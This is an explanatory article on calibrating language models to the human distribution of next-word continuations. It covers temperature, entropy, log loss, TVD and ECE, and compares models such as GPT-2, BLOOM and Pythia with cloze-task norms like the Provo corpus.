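# Should language models match the spread of human continuations? Calibration, diversity and sharpness

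## How a language model spreads probability over continuations

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The text so far is the context, and whatever follows it, whether one word or ten pages, is a continuation. Suppose 100 people each add one word to "She put the kettle on and made some", and 70 write "tea" while 30 write "coffee". Given the same opening, a language model assigns 95% to "tea" and 5% to "coffee". (This example is invented, and real people would also write other words, such as "soup" and "noodles".) "Tea" is the most likely word for both the people and the model, but the model's probability for "coffee" is only a sixth of the share of people who wrote it.

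A gap like this raises the questions of whether models' probabilities match the shares in which people give each continuation, and whether they should. Measurement can't answer the second question, which depends on what somebody wants from the model. A company that uses a model to stand in for its customers needs it to represent the coffee drinkers, while somebody who asks for the boiling point of water doesn't need the full range of popular guesses.

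### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts one token at a time. Most recent models use byte-pair encoding, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). The method began in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to split words. It starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and repeats, so common words end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces.

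In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. This is less true of other languages. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of a 12-word German title that takes up 27 tokens. The difference matters little for "tea" and "coffee", but it might matter for a rarer answer such as "rooibos", because people supply the whole word while the model assigns a probability to each piece. If the first piece gets 2% and the second gets 90% given the first, the whole word gets 1.8%.

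The probabilities come out of a neural network in two steps. The network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(scoreⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. At each step, the network produces only a list like this, called the next-token distribution, and not yet a text.

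### Drawing a text from the distribution

To generate text, a program usually samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to the model's probabilities. It then adds the token to the end of the context and runs the network again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, once "all" is added, the new distribution gives "the" a probability of 77%. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end. Because each token becomes part of the context, it changes the probabilities of everything after it. A story in which she made coffee is more likely to mention beans later than one in which she made tea.

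The program could also take the most probable token every time, which is greedy decoding. On the kettle sentence it would always produce "tea", whether the model gave "tea" a probability of 95%, 70% or 51%. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and in practice large models mostly use sampling instead. The variety of the output therefore depends on how the program picks tokens as well as on the model's distribution. Even a model whose probabilities match the human shares exactly can produce the same answer for every user if the program always takes the most probable token.

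A setting called temperature lies between these two. It reshapes the distribution before the draw: the program divides every score by the temperature and then applies softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between scores and make the most likely token more likely, while higher ones shrink the gaps and flatten the distribution. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and 0.1 raises it to 95%. At 10, all four probabilities are between 23% and 27%.

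In the kettle example, a temperature of about 0.29 would turn a model with the human 70/30 split into one that draws "tea" 95% of the time. A temperature of about 3.5 would bring the 95/5 model back to 70/30, but the same temperature applies to every context. If people split 95/5 on some other sentence and the model already matches them, a temperature of 3.5 would change its split to 70/30 there too, and it would no longer match.

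### Measuring spread and mismatch

The standard measures are all based on surprise. If a model gives an outcome probability p, the surprise when that outcome occurs is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprise of 0. In the 95/5 model, "tea" has a surprise of 0.05 and "coffee" has a surprise of 3.00.

Entropy is the average surprise of draws from a distribution, reckoned by that distribution's own probabilities. For the human answers it comes to

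0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61

and for the model

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.20.

These entropies are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Claude Shannon, who brought entropy to the study of language, used binary digits, or bits, instead. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) defines entropy as the average number of bits per letter that the most efficient code needs. The entropy of the human answers is 0.88 bits. In either unit, the model's distribution is much more concentrated than the human one, and such a distribution is usually called sharp.

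Both entropy figures describe the model alone, and the 0.20 can be calculated without asking anyone about kettles. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) makes the same distinction for forecasts in general, including weather forecasts. Sharpness is a property of the forecast only, while calibration is a joint property of the forecast and what then happens, so a sharp forecast can be very good or very bad depending on the outcome.

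Log loss, also called cross-entropy, brings the people in. It is the average surprise when the people supply the outcomes and the model supplies the probabilities:

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 3.00 = 0.93

Nearly all of the loss, 0.90, comes from the 30 people who wrote "coffee". The model does very well on the 70 who wrote "tea", but this lowers the loss by far less than the "coffee" answers raise it.

Some of that 0.93 is nobody's fault. People's answers vary, and even a model that knew the shares exactly would average 0.61, the human entropy. What remains is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the extra loss from using the wrong distribution:

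0.93 − 0.61 = 0.32

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it isn't symmetric. When the answers come from people, it most heavily penalizes a model that gives little probability to something people often write. A model that gave "coffee" no probability would have an infinite loss as soon as one person wrote it.

### Why log loss rewards matching

Developers train language models by minimising log loss on enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. As shown above, log loss is human entropy plus KL divergence. Training cannot change how much people vary, so it can only reduce the KL divergence, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. Minimising log loss is therefore equivalent to matching the human shares, not to finding the most likely next word. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for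 Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for using such models to imitate people on this equivalence.

On a single training example, the loss is the surprise of the actual next token alone. If that token is "tea", the loss is lowest when the model gives tea 100%. Training moves the model towards 70/30 only over many examples, because some of the texts read "coffee". Each "tea" raises the score for tea in proportion to the probability the model gave to other tokens, and each "coffee" lowers that score in proportion to the probability the model gave to tea. For the 95/5 model, 70 "tea" examples raise the score with a total weight of 70 × 0.05 = 3.5 and 30 "coffee" examples lower it with a total weight of 30 × 0.95 = 28.5, so the probability of tea falls. At 70%, the totals are 70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7, both 21, and the model stays where it is.

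The logarithm matters here, as a comparison with two other ways of scoring the same answers shows. One averages the probability the model gave to each person's answer. The other counts how often the model's top guess matched the person's answer.

| Model's probability for "tea" | Model's entropy | Log loss (lower is better) | Average probability of the human answer (higher is better) | Top guess correct (higher is better) |
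|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 50% (a tie) |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 70% |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 0.70 | 70% |

Log loss is best when the model gives "tea" a probability of 70%. The average probability keeps rising until the model gives "tea" 100%, so a model trained to maximize it would always answer "tea". Counting top guesses gives 70% and 95% the same score. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The logarithmic score and the Brier score, which uses squared errors, are both strictly proper, so log loss isn't the only score that rewards matching the true probabilities. Rewarding only the top guess is proper but not strictly proper, because some other reports do as well as the true probabilities.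 Despite its "intuitive appeal", the average-probability score isn't proper at all.

A real model can fall short of what the training objective rewards. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) states the result on the condition that the model can represent the true distribution. The exact kettle sentence may also appear only once in the training text, or never, so the model has to estimate the shares from similar sentences. The shares it learns also reflect the people who wrote the training text. Jurafsky and Martin note that a disproportionate part of that text comes from people in the United States and other developed countries. Their choice of drinks may differ from that of the 100 people in the example.

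### Base models and post-trained models

A model that has had only this training in prediction is a base model. It continues text, so it may not follow an instruction. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since lists of similar requests exist, but it doesn't explain the moon landing.

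Developers fix this with post-training, which the textbook divides into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model still minimises log loss, but on a collection of instructions with suitable responses, and only the response counts towards the loss. The model is therefore still trained to match a distribution, but the target is now the responses in the collection rather than human writing at large. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better, and makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in mathematics or logic that a program can check, and training favours the attempts marked correct.

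Neither of the last two stages scores the model against the share of people who give each answer. If raters prefer "tea", then "tea" earns a higher reward, and nothing in the reward itself keeps "coffee" at 30%. How much this narrows a model's spread in practice, and through which mechanisms, are empirical questions.

There is some direct evidence that the two kinds of model differ as the kettle example suggests. Kang and colleagues had seven openly available models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, continue conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats between people and AI systems. For each model, they compared how predictable its own output was under the model with how predictable the human speaker's actual words were. For the base models, the two were nearly equal. For the instruction-tuned models, their own output was very predictable and the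 human turns were much less so, as with the 95/5 model, which has an entropy of 0.20 and a log loss of 0.93. Only the tuned versions were instructed to simulate the user, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A model's entropy and log loss can be nearly equal even when its probabilities don't match the human shares. The model in the first row of the table splits 50/50 between "tea" and "coffee". Its entropy and log loss are both 0.69, but its probabilities differ from the shares of people who drink each. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) treats the agreement of these two quantities as separate from how well the model predicts. Checking whether a model matches people on a given context requires comparing its probabilities with the human shares for that context.

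Anyone who can run a base model with released weights can read those probabilities directly. Commercial assistants often don't allow this. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message returned when someone requests token probabilities from reasoning models, and a post in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows a GPT-5 model accepting only a temperature of 1. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. A researcher can still give such a model the kettle sentence many times and count the answers, but the count is imprecise for rare answers. If the true probability of "coffee" is 5%, 100 draws will typically give an estimate between 3% and 7%.

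## Whose continuations count as the human distribution

To compare a model with people, researchers need a human reference distribution, which gives the relative frequency of each continuation of one context among a stated group of people. They can get this distribution in several ways, which produce different frequencies.

### The cloze task

The usual method is the cloze task, in which many people each supply the next word of the same unfinished text. The share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. Wilson Taylor introduced the procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a passage is, reasoning that readers can fill in more blanks in an easy text. Taylor deleted words at random or mechanically. Matuschak, in reading notes on Taylor's *"Cloze Procedure"*, stresses the contrast with ordinary sentence-completion tests, where the test writer chooses the blanks. Comparisons with language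 models mostly show people only the text before the blank, since that is all the model gets.

Two collections of answers matter most here. The first is *The Provo Corpus*, for which Luke and Christianson (2017) took 55 passages of about 50 words from online news, popular science magazines and old fiction. They recruited 470 participants at Brigham Young University in Utah, with an average age of 21. Each saw the first word of a passage and guessed the second, then saw the first two and guessed the third, and so on to the end. This gave nearly 2,700 contexts with about 40 answers each. One passage begins "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still". The writer's next word was "blocked", which 7% of participants guessed. The most common guesses were "closed" and "covered".

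For *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) wrote their own sentences and left off the last word. They collected at least 100 answers to each from 303 online workers in the United States, whose average age was 40. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94% wrote "sour", and the answers had an entropy of 0.48 bits. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people gave 11 different answers, most often "hive" (43%) and "swarm" (19%), with an entropy of 2.66 bits.

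The Peelle sentences deliberately range from easy to hard to predict. In connected prose like the Provo passages, contexts where one answer gets more than two thirds of the guesses are fairly rare, so an average score covers a different mix of contexts in each collection. The Provo passages may also have been in a model's training data, including the real next words. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, think the Peelle sentences are unlikely to have been in the training data.

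Researchers also have to decide which answers count as the same. Peelle and colleagues counted "bee hive", "beehive" and the misspelling "behive" as one answer but kept "hive" separate. Merging "hive" with "beehive" would raise the most common answer's share from 43% to 47%. They changed only about 1% of all answers when combining variants, so the effect on averages is probably small.

### Guesses, written text and what a population would say

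The cloze task records what people guess when a researcher asks them. These guesses can differ from what writers wrote after the same words, and from what members of a chosen population, such as British adults or a company's customers, would say for themselves. Someone who drinks only coffee might still guess "tea" for the kettle sentence because they know that most people make tea.

The instructions steer participants toward either predicting the writer's next word or giving their own. Luke and Christianson told participants, "Please type the word that you think will come next", which asks for a prediction about the writer. Peelle and colleagues asked for "the first word that enters your mind", which is closer to asking what the participant would say. *Not that cloze* (Bautista and Martin, 2026) points out that both kinds of wording are in use.

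Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, compared guesses with written text directly. This is difficult because most contexts of any length occur only once, which gives one written continuation and no shares. They therefore chose 300 four-word sentence openings that each occurred at least 250 times in a trillion words of web text, and 134 students in San Diego continued them. Some of the results:

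| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Share of students' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a cup of | coffee | 39.6% | 28% |
| | tea | 39.1% | 61% |
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| | fall | 2.3% | 19% |

Across all the openings, the two shares had a correlation of 0.52 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.59 when Smith and Levy took the written shares from scanned books instead.

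The guesses were more spread out than the written text. Smith and Levy fitted a formula in which a word's share of the guesses is proportional to its share of the written text raised to a power, with adjustments for properties of the word. With a power of 1, the guesses would match the text, and with a higher power, they would favour the most likely word more than the text does. The estimate was 0.79. Temperature reshapes a distribution by the same formula, so the students' guesses resemble draws from the written text at a temperature of about 1.27. The flattening was stronger where one word dominates the written continuations, as "role" does.

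The students also favoured familiar words, concrete words and words that the opening brings to mind. For example, "winter" makes people think of "fall", but "fall" seldom follows "winter and" because writers usually put "fall and winter" in that order. Web text has its own peculiarities. After "It usually takes the", 34% of web continuations were "form", but only 1.5% of students guessed it. "Cake" made up 8% of the guesses but never followed that opening in the web text.

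Smith and Levy tested whether the gap arises only because people behave oddly in an untimed guessing task. They had 38 students read sentences built on these openings word by word, since people read expected words faster. Cloze probabilities helped predict reading times even after controlling for web frequencies, but web frequencies added nothing after controlling for cloze probabilities. At least some of the gap therefore seems to reflect what readers expect. Smith and Levy call this conclusion provisional, and the cloze effect was no longer statistically significant with book frequencies and a full set of controls.

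This complicates testing base models, because they learn from written text but researchers usually test them against people's guesses. A base model that had learned the web frequencies perfectly would give "role" a probability of 94%. It would look far too sharp compared with the students' 42%, although it had done exactly what log loss rewards. The two targets also differ widely on the Peelle sentences. Jacobs and Grobol scored each answer by how often it follows the preceding few words in Wikipedia, and the rank correlation between these scores and the cloze probabilities was only 0.18. The correlation must be low partly because such a score ignores most of the sentence.

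Log loss on new text avoids the problem because it needs only the word the writer chose in each context, and the loss is averaged over many contexts. But it can't show whether a model is too sharp in a particular context. Testing that requires many human continuations of the same context, and except for short, common phrases, getting them means asking people.

### What 40 answers can resolve

Suppose that 2% of a population would finish the kettle sentence with "rooibos". Each respondent fails to give it with probability 0.98, so the chance that none of 40 respondents gives it is

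0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45

If 2% of people would write "rooibos", a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing the word, and it would take about 150 respondents to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A sample of 40 can never show the true share, because a single respondent counts for 2.5%.

Estimates for common words are more accurate, but still not very precise. If the true share of "tea" is 70%, the share in about 95% of samples of 40 answers will fall between 56% and 84%. With 100 answers, the range is 61% to 79%.

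Sampling errors add up when many answers are possible. The total variation distance (TVD), a common measure of the gap between two distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a very open context has 50 possible next words, each with a true share of 2%, a sample of 40 answers will miss about 22 of them on average. A model with exactly the right probabilities would then have an average TVD of 0.45 from the sample, or 0.27 with 100 answers. On the kettle sentence, with its 70/30 split, such a model would average only 0.06 with 40 answers. A comparison that ignores sampling error will therefore tend to show the largest mismatch where people vary most, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

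Small samples also make the human distribution look sharper than it is. The 50 equally likely words have an entropy of 5.6 bits, but the entropy estimated from 40 answers can't exceed 5.3 bits, even if all the answers differ. The model's log loss on the answers doesn't have this bias, but subtracting an understated human entropy from it overstates the KL divergence.

Sparse data may explain part of the mismatch researchers find on rare words. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *surprisal is Not a Theory* as one reason three small models agree less with the Peelle answers at low probabilities.

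Resolution also helps explain an odd result in reading research. A word's surprise under a language model often predicts its reading time better than its cloze probability does, even though cloze probabilities come from people. Some psychologists have concluded that models should replace the cloze task. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, first reproduced the result with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on four English datasets with six measures of reading time. GPT-2 did better than cloze probability on four of the six, all from eye-tracking. On the other two, where readers press a key to reveal each word, neither predictor worked very well and the difference between them was not significant.

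They then degraded GPT-2's probabilities in three ways to find out where the advantage came from:

- **Resolution.** They drew as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers for each context, and used the counts in place of the exact probabilities.
- **Similar words.** They grouped GPT-2's vocabulary into clusters and gave every word the total probability of its cluster. If "couch" and "sofa" fell into the same cluster, the two became equally likely.
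- **Rare words.** They removed infrequent words from the distribution and left them all with the same tiny probability.

Each change made GPT-2 significantly worse at predicting reading times. When its probabilities were replaced with counts, GPT-2 lost its advantage over the cloze data, and on the Provo passages the human answers now explained reading times that the GPT-2 counts didn't. The counts are crude partly because a word that nobody gives still needs a nonzero probability for its logarithm to be defined. Nair and Oh added 1 to each word's count and 200 to the total, so with 40 answers any missing word gets 1/240, or about 0.4%, whether its true share is 2% or one in a million.

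A good part of the model's advantage thus comes from having precise numbers, so the advantage is weak evidence that GPT-2 estimates people's expectations better than the answers of 40 people do. Nair and Oh leave open whether readers' expectations distinguish between near-synonyms and between rare words as finely as the model does. They also doubt that more answers alone would fix the cloze task, since it gives people time to reflect that they don't have when reading. By contrast, *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences* found that people's ratings of each word's predictability were better than model estimates at predicting brain responses and key-press reading times.

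### One shared distribution or many different people

Combining people's answers into a single distribution assumes that everyone chooses a word by the same random process with the same probabilities, so that 100 answers from 100 people are as good as 100 answers from one person. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) call this assumption "strong but usually implicit" in *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned*.

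The kettle data can't test this. The 70/30 split could come from 70 people who would always write "tea" and 30 who would always write "coffee", or from 100 people who each write "tea" 70% of the time. Asking everyone twice would separate the two cases, supposing they forget their first answer. Everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) would in the second. Neither Provo nor Peelle and colleagues set out to collect repeated answers from the same person to the same context, so their shares mix variation among people with variation within one person. The difference starts to matter once a person writes more than one word, because someone who always chooses "coffee" will still choose it later in the same text.

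A single answer also leaves out the other words a person had in mind. *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) describes cloze probability as an aggregate of each individual's top prediction, whereas each person probably expects several words to different degrees. The way answers are collected may therefore matter, and Frade, Santi and Raposo (2023) investigated its effect on norms for 807 Portuguese sentences in *Filling the gap*. Suppose 70 of 100 people finish the kettle sentence with "tea" and 30 with "coffee" when allowed one answer, but 90 give "tea" and 90 give "coffee" when allowed several. At least 80 people must have given both, so the 70/30 split would mostly reflect which word came to mind first.

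People also differ in what they expect. *Predictive language processing revealing usage-based variation* compared recruiters, job-seekers and people not looking for a job, who have read very different amounts of job advertisements. It tested whether a person's own completions predict how fast that person processes the next words better than other people's completions do. If everyone shared one distribution, a person's own completion would not improve predictions based on how often the group gave each completion, but the evidence suggested that it did.

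The shares therefore depend on whom the researchers ask. Suppose 80% of British respondents and 20% of American ones write "tea". A sample with equal numbers of each would put "tea" at 50%, and a model that matched it would be off by 30 percentage points for each group. Adding more contexts doesn't solve this problem. The 303 people in the Peelle norms gave over 326,000 answers, more than 1,000 each on average, so any habits they share affect the whole collection. Whether one population should be the target is partly an ethical question, but researchers have to name a population in any case.

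The choice of people changes the numbers more in some contexts than in others. Hamberger, Friedman and Rosen (1996), in *Completion norms collected from younger and older adults for 198 sentence contexts*, found that adults of all ages gave very similar answers, but the sentences were designed to draw the same word from nearly everyone. Bautista and Martin found that how strongly a sentence narrows people's answers depends on the language and, for bilinguals, on which language is dominant. The Provo participants were young adults at one American university, so the shares of them giving each answer are probably a safer guide to how other English speakers would continue "He played a key" than to what they would say somebody makes after putting the kettle on.

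## Do models match human next-word guesses?

A language model matches people on a context if its probability for each continuation equals the share of people who give that continuation. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) calls this calibration to human uncertainty. The paper defines it for programs that sort text into a few categories, but it also applies to next words if we treat each word as a category.

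No real model matches exactly, so they measure the distance with TVD. On the kettle sentence, with people at 70/30 and the model at 95/5, it comes to

½ × (|0.95 − 0.70| + |0.05 − 0.30|) = 0.25

If the model wrote 100 endings, 25 of them would have to change from "tea" to "coffee" to match the human answers. Averaging the TVD over many contexts gives one score for the whole model.

Baan and colleagues also use two cruder measures. One is the model's entropy minus the human entropy, here 0.20 − 0.61 = −0.41 nats. The other is whether the model ranks the answers in the same order as people do, which the 95/5 model does because both put "tea" first. A model that gave "tea" 30% and "coffee" 70% would match the human entropy, but it would reverse the ranking and have a TVD of 0.40.

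### Why expected calibration error misleads

Machine-learning researchers usually use "calibration" differently, to mean that a model's confidence in its top answer matches how often that answer is correct. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 90 of them are correct, the gap is 0.

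Expected calibration error (ECE) requires a correct answer. Where people disagree, researchers often use the most common human answer, and Baan and colleagues show that ECE then penalizes a model for matching people. Suppose people split 40/30/30 among three words in every context, and a model copies the split exactly. The model gives its top word a probability of only 0.4, but that word always counts as correct because it is the most common human answer, so the ECE is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Giving the top word a probability of 1 would lower the ECE to 0 but raise the total variation distance (TVD) between the model and the people from 0 to 0.6.

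The test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A perfect copy of the human judgements had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, had an ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the people. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its ECE to 0.03, but lowered its average total variation distance (TVD) from the human judgements only from 0.26 to 0.22 and reduced the number of sentence pairs on which it matched people almost perfectly. Earlier annotators had disagreed on the pairs in ChaosNLI, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary data.

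The trouble comes from counting the majority answer as correct. If the correct answer is instead the word that one randomly chosen person gave, the exact copy is right 40% of the time with 40% confidence, so its ECE is 0. But this version of ECE checks only the top word, and only on average. Suppose 90% of people give the top word in one context and 50% in another, and a model gives it 70% in both. The model is right 70% of the time overall, so its ECE is 0, but its prediction is off by 20 percentage points in each context.

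### GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT on the Provo passages

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, measured the TVD between models and people on the Provo passages. They tested the smallest GPT-2, BLOOM (an open 176-billion-parameter model from 2022), and an early ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, all of which are now outdated.

People supply whole words but models produce tokens, so Ilia and Aziz had GPT-2 and BLOOM write several tokens after the context, joined them and kept the first complete word. They asked ChatGPT for a word directly. They drew 1,000 words per context from GPT-2. To limit the cost, they drew only 40 per context from each of the larger models, and only for a random subset of the contexts. They used the share of draws that produced a word as the model's probability for that word.

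Two groups of people wouldn't give identical answers either, so a total variation distance (TVD) of 0 isn't a realistic target for a model. The control was a comparison between two halves of the respondents to each context.

| Source of the answers | Average TVD from people | ECE, with the most common human answer as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the respondents | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
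| GPT-2, trained further on Provo passages | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 at temperature 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 times for one word | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Every model was much further from people than the two halves were from each other. ECE gives a very different ranking, with people last and ChatGPT's list of 40 words first. If the words on such a list are mostly different, each has a share of about 2.5%, so the top word has low confidence and is also seldom the most common human answer. ECE measures only the gap between that confidence and how often the top word is correct, and here the gap is small. With the writer's actual next word as the correct answer, GPT-2's ECE was only 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the human answers. Training on log loss should produce roughly that result, but it didn't bring GPT-2's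 probabilities close to people's guesses.

The ECE results also help show how bad GPT-2's TVD of 0.64 is. The full set of human answers had an ECE of 0.60 against its own majority so, as in the 40/30/30 example, the most common answer had an average share of about 40%. A program that always wrote the most common human answer would have an average TVD of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, slightly better than GPT-2 and about level with BLOOM. Such a program would need to know the human answers in advance, but GPT-2's varied answers were still no closer to the human distribution than a single well-chosen word would have been.

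ChatGPT hardly varied its word over 40 requests. If it had repeated one word in each context, a TVD of 0.76 would mean that only 24% of people, on average, gave that word. The wording of the request may partly explain the mismatch, since ChatGPT was asked for a "plausible continuation", while the Provo participants had to predict the next word.

There is evidence against two simple explanations for GPT-2's score. One is that the Provo passages were unlike its training text, but the TVD rose slightly after further training on passages from the same collection. The other is that GPT-2 merely chose different words of the same kind. Ilia and Aziz tested this by recalculating the TVD over parts of speech, which counts "tea" and "coffee" together as nouns, and then over clusters of words with similar meanings. Both times, the two halves of the human responses still agreed better with each other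 than the model did with people. These versions are less exact because the software that tags and clusters words makes mistakes.

To put the gap in more practical terms, they replaced a random share of GPT-2's distributions with those of one half of the respondents and compared the result with the other half. The scores looked similar to the human ones only after they had replaced about 60% of the distributions. "Similar" is fairly generous, since the average TVD would still be about 0.51 (0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.64).

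GPT-2 matched human guesses best where the context left little choice, for example where a verb calls for a particular preposition, and worst where many words fit. The best predictor of its TVD in a context was how much the two halves of the human answers differed, while the length of the context made no difference. Part of this pattern is sampling error, because each context has only about 40 human answers.

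A later test included an instruction-tuned model. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, found an average TVD of 0.81 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model from 2024, on a held-out part of the Provo passages. GPT-2 had 0.61 on the same contexts and the human halves had 0.44. Adding an example to the prompt, with the answers of 39 people to another context, only brought Mistral down to 0.78. (They then trained both models on several human answers per context, which helped much more.)

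### Too little probability for popular answers

TVD measures the size of a mismatch but not its direction. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) compared three models with the Provo answers and found that the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words such as nouns and verbs.

Jacobs and Grobol found the same problem on the Peelle sentences with Pythia, a family of base models of different sizes trained on the same text. In the best of them, with 2.8 billion parameters, words that 75% of people gave had a probability of only about 25% on average. The averages were about right for words that 1% of people gave and for words that everyone gave, but many words in between got around half their human share. Rescaling the probabilities of just the words people gave, so that they added up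 to 100%, didn't remove the shortfall, except perhaps for the most popular answers.

Pythia looks too flat next to people's guesses, whereas Smith and Levy's comparison would suggest that a model that had learned written text perfectly would look too sharp.

The mismatch is probably partly because people were finishing a sentence, while a base model continues a text. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", Jacobs and colleagues list "new" among the top five continuations of a small Pythia model, and "black" and "bad" among GPT-2's. All three make sense if a noun follows, but they are odd last words. The Provo contexts mostly stop in the middle of a sentence, so this difference can't explain much of the mismatch there.

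The models also often ranked the answers in the wrong order. In the analysis by Jacobs and colleagues, which used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the most common human answer came first in the model's ranking only 28% of the time. If a model has the right order but the wrong spread, a different temperature might be enough to fix it. Temperature can't fix the wrong order, because it never changes which token is most likely, so the model would need to produce different scores.

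Larger models match human guesses better within the Pythia family, which Jacobs and Grobol tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smaller models' predictions are closer to simple counts of which word follows the previous few. The rank correlation with such counts was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the largest, so the larger models seem to make more use of the rest of the sentence.

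But the gain from size is modest. The largest model's probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.485 with the human shares, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues got 0.452 from the 160-million-parameter version in a similar analysis. On the Provo passages, BLOOM had about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its TVD was only 0.03 lower. Both comparisons use models that are weak by 2026 standards, so they don't establish how well a current base model would do.

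### Too flat and too sharp

Two models can have the same TVD for opposite reasons. Suppose a second model gives "tea" 45% and "coffee" 30% on the kettle sentence, and spreads the other 25% evenly over 25 words that nobody wrote:

| | "tea" | "coffee" | 25 other words | Entropy (nats) | TVD from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Sharp model | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
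| Flat model | 45% | 30% | 25% | 1.87 | 0.25 |

The two models also need opposite changes in temperature. Lowering it to 0.5 cuts the flat model's TVD to 0.01 but raises the sharp model's to 0.30. GPT-2's TVD on the Provo passages fell only from 0.64 to 0.61 at this temperature, so its main fault can't have been that it was too flat overall. It must often have favoured the wrong words, or been too flat in some contexts and too sharp in others.

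Comparing entropies shows whether a model's guesses are more or less spread out than people's. Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026), in *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, made this comparison for English and German sentences that people had completed. On the English sentences, which came from the Peelle collection, the largest GPT-2's entropy was on average 1.64 bits above the human figure. GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant from 2024, was instructed to imitate 100 people of different ages and backgrounds, but its entropy, calculated directly from its token probabilities, was 0.40 bits below the human figure with one prompt and 1.54 bits below with another.

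The method greatly affected the result. When the researchers instead estimated entropy from 100 sampled answers per sentence, using a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety, GPT-4o's entropy was 1.06 bits too high with the first prompt and 0.61 bits too low with the second. OpenAI's interface also returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which limits the entropy to 4.3 bits and makes the model look sharper than it is. An assistant's spread over next words therefore depends partly on the prompt and on how researchers measure it.

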